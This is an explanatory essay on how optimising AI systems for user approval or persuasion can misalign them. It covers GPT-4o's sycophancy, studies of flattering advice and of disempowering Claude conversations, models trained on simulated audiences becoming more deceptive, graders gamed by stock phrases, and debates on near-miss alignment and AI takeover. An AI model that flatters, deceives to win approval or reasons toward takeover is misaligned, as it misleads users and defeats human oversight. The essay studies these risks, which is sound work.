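A thumbs-up also records only that somebody liked an answer when they read it, which correlates with whether the answer was good for them but isn't the same thing. Giving the thumbs data less weight limits the damage from this error but doesn't correct it.

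Another measurement failure contributed to the model's release. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, then judged the update partly by trial users' thumbs ratings. Those ratings were likely to be good whether the model had become more useful or more flattering, so OpenAI could not use them to tell which had happened. The expert testers' unease was better evidence because OpenAI had not trained the model to please them.

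Most of OpenAI's remedies concern measurement. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release. It would do so even if trial results looked good and only people's judgement suggested a problem. The safety tests that could already block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, but here the people at risk were ordinary users who wanted advice. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

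OpenAI also proposed changing the weights. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when people come to regret the advice they followed. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues' examples show that a system that plans further ahead may gain more by changing what satisfies people. For example, someone who has come to depend on an assistant's approval might rate it highly for years.

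### Whether people prefer advice that flatters them

OpenAI gave no figures for how much users prefer agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this preference and some of its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that, on average, the models endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did.

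One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the author was in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one author who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish with them, but GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable".

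The researchers calculated these rates using only answers that took a clear position, which for the general advice questions meant a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper. In the Reddit test, the models had to give a verdict without the explanation that might have softened it. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and the tests ended in August 2025, so the rates don't describe the assistants people use now.

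The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a modified version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing their own behaviour. The table gives the effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

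| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these effects. They were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

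Participants also preferred the flattering version. In the preprint's two experiments, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They called it objective or fair about as often as other participants did the critical version. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour flattery, and a company that chose between models by counting return visits would favour it too.

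The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral group. In the live chat, the researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap in willingness to apologise may come from the critical version making people feel guilty. The experiments can't show whether the flattering version left people less willing to apologise than if they had consulted nobody. People also rated agreement above condemnation, but they might have given equally high ratings to a tactful answer that raised the other person's side.

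The live chat also used deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Straight after one conversation, the researchers asked people what they intended to do, but they didn't check what people did later.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it attracts users. The GPT-4o episode suggests that they have some, since OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked. But that model's flattery was obvious, and users might never complain about a milder form that they mistake for objectivity.

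### What users approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

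A single conversation seldom reveals somebody's values, so the researchers mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or where the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. For example, some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, choose the emojis, and decide how many hours to wait before replying. This potential doesn't always lead to harm, just as a doctor has similar power over a patient and may use it well.

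To protect users' privacy, language models read and rated the conversations. In a check, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude agreed with users that they were the targets of elaborate conspiracies. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

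The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so an overall average would mostly reflect programmers' conversations. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot misled only a few gameable users, so its behavior would also be hard to spot in an average.

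The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted for them and regretted it immediately. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice won't return to the chat to say so.

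Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval was still above average when users had adopted a distorted belief, but it was far below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own.

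People often show regret after those last two harms, whereas people with a false belief usually don't know it is false. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to penalise the harms that users notice and reward some that they don't. Penalising the noticeable harms makes the ratings useful, but a model trained on them might learn to avoid only those harms.

This evidence has limits. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People in distress may be grateful for any sympathetic reply, good or bad. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The study covers only Claude.

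In the same data, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but continued to rise gradually for months. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain it. The researchers could not tell whether the models had become worse, more vulnerable people had begun to leave feedback, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

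### Whether a better reward model corrects the problem

Anthropic can use training signals other than raw thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one, a reward model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

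This reward model did not share the apparent bias of the thumbs ratings, but it did not correct the assistant's existing behaviour either. If the reward model omitted respect for users' autonomy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would suggest that optimisation drives that respect to its minimum. The observed result was milder. Perhaps answers can respect autonomy without losing much reward, or honesty already covers part of what respecting autonomy requires. Choosing from 32 answers also applies less optimisation pressure than training.

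Sharma and colleagues recommend adding empowerment to the training objective as a separate signal. That signal would be another proxy, and their experiment shows how it could go wrong. The language model that graded the answers sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those grades could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

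### Training models to win an audience

Thumbs ratings are supposed to track usefulness, but a business might instead train a model on a non-welfare term, such as sales. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

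GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or story. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the version shown below, they also trained each model to predict what the audience thought of each message. They trained on 1,024 items for each task and tested on 1,024 others, using GPT-4o to detect misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages.

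| Task | Model | Win rate against its original version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou call this trade of alignment for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain". Their abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is about three extra posts in every hundred. It also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but each figure comes from a different version of Llama, trained by a different method.

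Many of the false statements were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, but the product description did not mention silicone. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. The higher death toll would hardly win over any readers, so the error may be a side effect of learning to write vivid, specific posts.

Deception probably wasn't the main reason the trained models won. Only 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches won because of the falsehood, and would otherwise have won half the time, that would explain only 1.3 percentage points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in win rate. If GPT-4o's counts are about right, most of the gain came from ordinary persuasion, and a penalty for false claims might have removed much of the harm without losing many sales. El and Zou suggest using such checks during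 training but did not test them, and they caution that no set of checks would catch every kind of bad behaviour.

The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not reward accuracy, whereas real customers can read reviews or return a product. When El and Zou described the simulated audience with demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies, the trained models usually won by larger margins. However, averaged over both models and both training methods, election disinformation did not rise, and social media disinformation rose by 9% instead of 71%. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18%.

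El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the simulated win rate. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make a model more persuasive to real people, at least for sales pitches. The test did not show whether those people were more likely to be deceived.

Model providers can limit this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

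### Whether assistants improve people's lives

Studies that look for harm can't show whether people are better off overall with an assistant. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, on the psychological effects of sustained AI use. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper reports that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but it does not improve their well-being.

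A lack of measurable benefit isn't evidence of harm, and these trials leave out much of what assistants do. A programmer who fixes an error in ten minutes instead of an hour has benefited, even if a well-being questionnaire doesn't detect it. This kind of conversation is the most common with Claude, and it seldom has much potential for disempowerment.

User approval is a better proxy for the quality of an answer in programming than in personal advice. A programmer can run the code before rating it, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good. A single weight on approval is therefore likely to be too low for programming or too high for personal advice. Developers could give approval more weight when users can check an answer, and rely more on other signals when they can't.

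## Whether a partly aligned system can be worse than an indifferent one

Correcting one weight in an objective does not always help if another weight stays wrong. In their 1956 paper on the theory of the second best, the economists Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, the best achievable outcome usually violates other conditions too, including some that could still be met. Meeting more of the conditions can therefore make things worse. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that Lipsey and Lancaster meant this result to cover all maximisation problems, not only those in economics.

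The conditions concern pairs of goods. Suppose growing one fewer apple frees enough land for two more pears, and people like an apple and a pear equally. Replacing some apples with pears would make them better off, so the current mix can't be the best. In the best mix, the rate at which people would swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can replace one with the other. The theorem describes what to do about the other goods when the two rates can't be made equal for one pair.

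*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example with three equally important goods. The first has no tax, and the second has a 10% tax that nobody can remove. If the third has a tax of up to 9.6%, abolishing that tax lowers welfare, even though leaving the third good untaxed would be best if the second were untaxed too. The best tax on the third good is 4.6%. The tax on the second good makes people buy too much of the other two, and a small tax on the third partly corrects this.

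The same can happen with the weights in a mixed objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed, all four attributes count equally toward welfare, which can be at most 20. Suppose revenue has a weight of 3 and well-being a weight of 1, and the designers can't change either. If engagement quality and diversity each have a weight of 2.5, welfare ends at 19.0. If the designers lower both weights to 1, so that these attributes correctly count the same as well-being, welfare falls to 17.3. Revenue rises from 6.3 to 8.7, while engagement quality and diversity fall.

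The theorem does not imply that partial corrections usually do harm. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, says that without studying the particular case, we can't tell whether meeting more of the conditions will be an improvement. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, says that the result concerns ratios between quantities that trade off against each other, and that it doesn't apply if each quantity contributes separately to the total. That exception seems too broad, because the goods in Lipsey's example do contribute separately and abolishing the tax still lowers welfare. When contributions are separate, the best balance stays the same only between things that the uncorrected error doesn't involve. In the feed, for example, engagement quality and diversity should still have equal weights.

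### When a pleasanter service does more harm

People can leave a service that treats them badly, so making it more pleasant can expose more of them to its remaining harms. As an invented example, suppose 100 people try a service designed only to exploit them. It is so unpleasant that 80 leave before they lose anything. The other 20 lose 1 unit of welfare each, for a total loss of 20. The company then adds a term for momentary satisfaction to the system's objective. Now 90 people stay and lose 0.5 units each, for a total loss of 45.

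The 20 people who would have stayed anyway are better off by 10 in total. But another 70 people now stay instead of leaving, and together they lose 35. A survey of current users would show only that the average loss had halved.

In the earlier example of a system that divides its effort between helping and exploiting people, more weight on helping always improved welfare, because the number of people affected never changed. When the number can change, the total may get worse before it gets better, as in these invented figures:

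| Weight on satisfaction | Users who stay | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −1.0 | −20 |
| Low | 60 | −0.8 | −48 |
| Medium | 90 | −0.5 | −45 |
| High | 95 | −0.1 | −9.5 |
| Very high | 98 | +0.2 | +19.6 |

The result also depends on where people go when they leave. If the 80 who leave the exploitative service move to a rival that costs them 0.5 each, the total without the satisfaction term is −60. With the term, 90 people stay and 10 move to the rival, for a total of −50. The term makes the total worse only if the rival costs people less than about 0.36 each.

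Researchers could test whether this happens in practice by randomly assigning new users to a version with the satisfaction term, a version without it, or no access at all. They would need to follow everyone, including those who quit, and measure things outside the service, such as sleep, spending and mood. If people offered the version with the term did worse on average than those offered the version without it, the term would have increased the harm. Comparing both groups with the people who had no access would show whether the service was harmful at all.

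Such an experiment would have to be large. Even leaving Facebook for several weeks had only a small effect on people's emotional state, and the difference between two versions of a feed could easily be smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. Large platforms could run an experiment of this size, since Meta's test on Reels was far larger.

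The evidence makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish it. Meta's survey term increased engagement, and leaving Facebook had a small benefit, but these findings come from different products and years. No experiment described here has shown that people who stayed because of a satisfaction term would have been better off leaving. Their choice to stay doesn't show that they benefited either, since students used platforms they would have paid to see everyone abandon. A welfare term may also make the remaining harm harder to notice. For example, filtering out lies led Williams and colleagues' booking assistant to discourage customers instead.

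### Near misses in powerful AI

A very powerful AI might not let people leave. The baseline is again an AI indifferent to people, such as a paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A near miss is an AI whose values are close to human values but wrong in a way that makes the outcome very bad. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that many near misses could cause far more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. An AI whose goals involve something like people may create a great many minds that can suffer, which a paperclip maximiser has less reason to do.

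In Tomasik's simplest case, an AI is meant to maximise V, a perfect description of human values, but a cosmic ray reverses the sign and the AI maximises −V instead. It then pursues the outcomes people consider worst, and a more accurate description of their values makes it better at finding them. Error-correcting memory could prevent this particular accident, and separate teams could check each other's work for a misplaced minus sign. A programmer's sign error did once affect the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

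A similar mistake in ordinary language contributed to the hacking of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The staff member who replied called it legitimate, which did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

In Tomasik's other case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but the AI slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is. It creates vast numbers of minds with conditions such as severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than in the reversed-sign case, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering. Tomasik considers this case slightly more realistic, though still too simple.

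The reversed sign matters most to people whose main aim is to prevent something rare. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while the same AI with its sign reversed would create the maximum. Giving an AI that aim therefore increases expected suffering if the chance of a reversal is more than about one in a million. The calculation counts only suffering, and the threshold depends entirely on the assumed default. If the default were one part in a hundred, the chance of a reversal would have to exceed about 1%. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He is less sure about writing that concern into an AI than about encouraging it in people.

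Which values are safest also depends on what goes wrong. An AI that valued happiness and gave suffering no weight would not seek out suffering if the sign of its goal were reversed. Without the reversal, though, it would probably try to fill the universe with happy minds, and it could build them wrongly. An AI whose only goal was to reduce suffering would have no reason to create those minds, but reversing its goal would be disastrous, because it would then try to increase suffering.

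People can also do harm through a limited concern for others. Tomasik gives the example of people who buy captive animals to release them as an act of mercy. In one case, Buddhist organisations ordered birds in bulk from retailers, and hunters waited to catch the birds again when they were freed. Hunters would not have trapped the birds for this purpose if nobody had cared about them. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes.

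### How the risk might change with more alignment research

Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and raises the most somewhere in between. If nobody did any alignment research, an AI's goals would have little to do with human values, and the risk of a near miss would be close to zero. Perfect research would also bring the risk to zero. In between, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, much as the harm in the table of users did. More research increases this risk before the peak and reduces it after. Nobody has measured where the peak is, and the curve doesn't include the good that alignment could do.

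Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. A paperclip maximiser might simulate suffering animals or people because the results were useful to it, and nothing in its goals would discourage this. An AI that tried to build happy minds but got them wrong might still understand human values well enough to avoid torture. Another near miss might misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created few minds that could suffer. Even a fully aligned AI could carry out people's desire for revenge. But an AI with something like a reversed sign in its goals could be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it might outweigh everything else. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have firm opinions. He suggests that people worried about near misses should study how to avoid them, since this would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research.

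People debating the curve online disagree about which side of the peak we are on. One analogy is a dartboard where the centre is worth many points, some other areas have large negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. If developers would otherwise miss the board, better aim could be dangerous. If they will hit it anyway, because they are sure to build AI with some human idea of happiness and suffering, better aim should bring them closer to the centre. That might still be dangerous, because the worst areas could be right next to the centre.

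Today's assistants learn from human writing and judgements, so developers who build on them are at least aiming for something close to human values. That is some reason to think that doing no alignment work would no longer be the safest option. It is weaker evidence about the goals of a much more powerful system, since a system can understand human values without sharing them.

A related dispute is whether a failed attempt at alignment would leave anyone alive. Some argue that it would probably produce an AI that wanted to keep its own reward signal high or had some other alien goal, and that such an AI would have no use for people. If people survived at all, alignment had probably worked. Others think that complete success is so unlikely that survivors would more probably live under an AI that had left out something important. Both arguments use the same formula, and invented numbers show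 how the answer depends on the inputs:

| Chance of full alignment | Chance people survive if it fails | Chance that survivors live under a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |

Experiments on present systems can't supply these inputs.

### Keeping an AI far from the worst outcomes

One response to near misses is to choose designs that can't easily turn into them. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. It recommends that any AI design be very different from designs that carry this risk. An AI that maximises V doesn't meet this recommendation, because changing one sign would make it maximise −V. It might also be open to extortion, since its complete description of human values identifies the worst possible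 threat.

An obvious patch is to add a decoy to the objective, but Arbital expects this to fail. The AI would maximise V + W, where W gives the lowest possible value to some harmless event, such as writing a particular meaningless code on a piece of paper. If the whole objective changed sign, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of bringing about what people fear most. Arbital's reason for doubt is that the AI would realise the event is a danger only because W penalises it, and so would have a reason to leave W out of any successor it built. The decoy would also give no protection if the error reversed only V.

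Arbital instead proposes an early AI that performs limited tasks and never receives a full description of human values, especially the part about fates worse than death. Its operators would approve the effects it may have, and it would avoid all others. In any training examples, they could label death and every worse outcome simply as "bad". Reversing the sign of its objective would not direct it towards torture, because it would have no information that distinguishes torture from death.

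According to Arbital, AI designers can stay much further away from outcomes worse than death than from ordinary existential risks. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, but outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target.

This proposal deliberately omits part of human welfare from the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that this can be disastrous. The proposal relies on the rule against unapproved effects to protect the omitted part, so it needs a reliable way to recognise those effects.

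One reader of the Arbital page objected that if an AI didn't distinguish death from worse fates, it would be indifferent when it had to choose between them. The reader added that it would also refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because values are comparisons. To learn that somebody values being free of pain, for instance, it would have to compare that with being in pain.

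### An AI that shares most human values

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a nearly complete set of human values could lead to a terrible future. Their example is a superintelligent AI that has every human value except a preference for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. The idea that losing one value could ruin everything is often called the fragility of value, and Cross and colleagues' theorems formalize it.

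Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this particular outcome is plausible. Engineers who could give an AI every value but one could almost certainly stop it from acting before they had finished. They mean the example to show that an AI's alignment is not a single quantity. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time does not necessarily have 95% of human values, and it may behave quite differently once it has more options.

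They also distinguish an AI that has only some human values from one that has all of them but gives them little weight. The second AI might satisfy its other goals and then spend a small share of its resources on a good future for people. The first would not, however many resources it had, because its goals would leave out part of what makes the future good.

This doesn't mean that alignment has to be perfect. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* accepts that people who knew what they were doing could build an AI that tolerated some errors. It denies only that a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly acceptable outcome.

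Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on an AI's slight concern for people, because very few kinds of concern would do people any good. An AI with a small preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

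An AI might also value something that people provide without valuing the people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, the site describes an AI that loves symmetry and a person who hopes it will keep people because their bodies are symmetrical. The AI could get more symmetry by using their atoms for something else. Even if it valued symmetry only in human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. The site makes the same objection to protecting people by making an AI love truth or beauty.

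Farming is a real case where partial interest led to worse treatment than indifference would have. Farm executives wanted eggs, and keeping hens in terrible conditions was the cheapest way to get them. Breeders produced chickens with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk. Conditions improve only when somebody cares about the chickens themselves. But by the same reasoning, farmers would stop keeping animals once they had a cheaper source of meat. A very capable AI might find a substitute for people almost at once, and the outcome would then be closer to extinction than to a farm.

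### The case that slight concern would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why an AI with no concern for people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to collect energy, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence that could compete with it, so killing them would be safer for the AI than watching them.

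Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that this would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. A powerful AI would also need very few resources to guard against rebellion. Because the AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more than the resources.

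A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observed that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, sparing people they hardly care about, or respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI valued people's survival as much as a millionth of its resources, it would be willing to use at least a thousand times what he estimates sparing them would take. He thinks such a preference is plausible because minds tend to develop messy collections of goals, and the AI would have a long history with the civilisation that made it. The AI might also spare people to trade with others who cared about them.

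Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, compared with the 99% he thought others assumed. He considered war between AI systems the most likely cause, since a delay of a few days could decide who won. Weak AI systems might also kill people while taking control, and some might dislike humans.

Another commenter suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone. This kind of respect avoids the problem of substitutes, because making a copy of a person is no substitute for leaving that person alone.

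Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that small differences in values would be catastrophic. One reason to agree is that people's values already differ, even after careful thought, yet few people would consider a future shaped by someone else's values as bad as extinction. If an AI's values fell within the range of human disagreement, the future it shaped might be no worse than one shaped by another person's values. This argument is weak if the AI's errors lie outside that range, as they would if a reversed sign in its objective made it pursue the opposite of what people value.

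Soares replied to Christiano that his own post was about an AI with no concern for humans at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, which he counted as killing everyone. He did not claim to be confident that people would get no future at all, and allowed that they might survive on a converted asteroid or in a zoo kept by aliens.

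### What the disagreement depends on

Soares and Christiano agree that an AI might have a small preference for human welfare, so much of their dispute is about what would satisfy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has the goal that happy humans exist, and that the resources one living person needs could run 1,000 simplified simulations that it counts as equally human. It would choose the simulations whether it devoted a billionth or half of its resources to this goal. Christiano argues that keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, but this protects them only if the AI's preference is for the particular people who already exist, or gives them some priority over possible replacements.

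The outcome also depends on how hard the AI optimises. The AI without a taste for novelty repeats one day because it looks for the single best one. If it chose each day at random from the best 10,000, people would get variety even though the AI did not value it. Similarly, an AI that was content once existing people were safe would have no reason to keep searching for something that fitted its idea of a person slightly better. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get exactly what it wants, which would make such accidental benefits unlikely. Christiano's argument is stronger the more an AI resembles a person with loosely held goals.

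People who predict the same outcome might still disagree about whether it would be worse than what an indifferent system would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if people kept only a billionth of the universe, because they compare it with everything people could have achieved. Somebody who mainly wants their family to live might consider the same outcome a rescue. Most of the futures in Yudkowsky and Soares's list are terrible compared with what was possible, but several, including the endlessly repeated best day, may be better than extinction. Only a few, such as a world run to satisfy people's spite, could plausibly be worse.

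Whether a partly aligned AI is worse than an indifferent one depends partly on how bad its worst outcomes could be. Let extinction count as 0 and a small but decent future as 1. Suppose an AI with slight concern for people has a 25% chance of producing the decent future and a 5% chance of producing a miserable one, and otherwise kills everyone. On average, it is worse than an AI that always kills everyone only if the miserable future scores below −5. If the miserable future could be as bad as −1,000, because the AI creates huge numbers of suffering minds, a 1 in 4,000 chance of it would cancel out the 25% chance of a decent one. Somebody who cares only about preventing suffering would give the decent future no value, and so would prefer extinction whenever survival involved any suffering.
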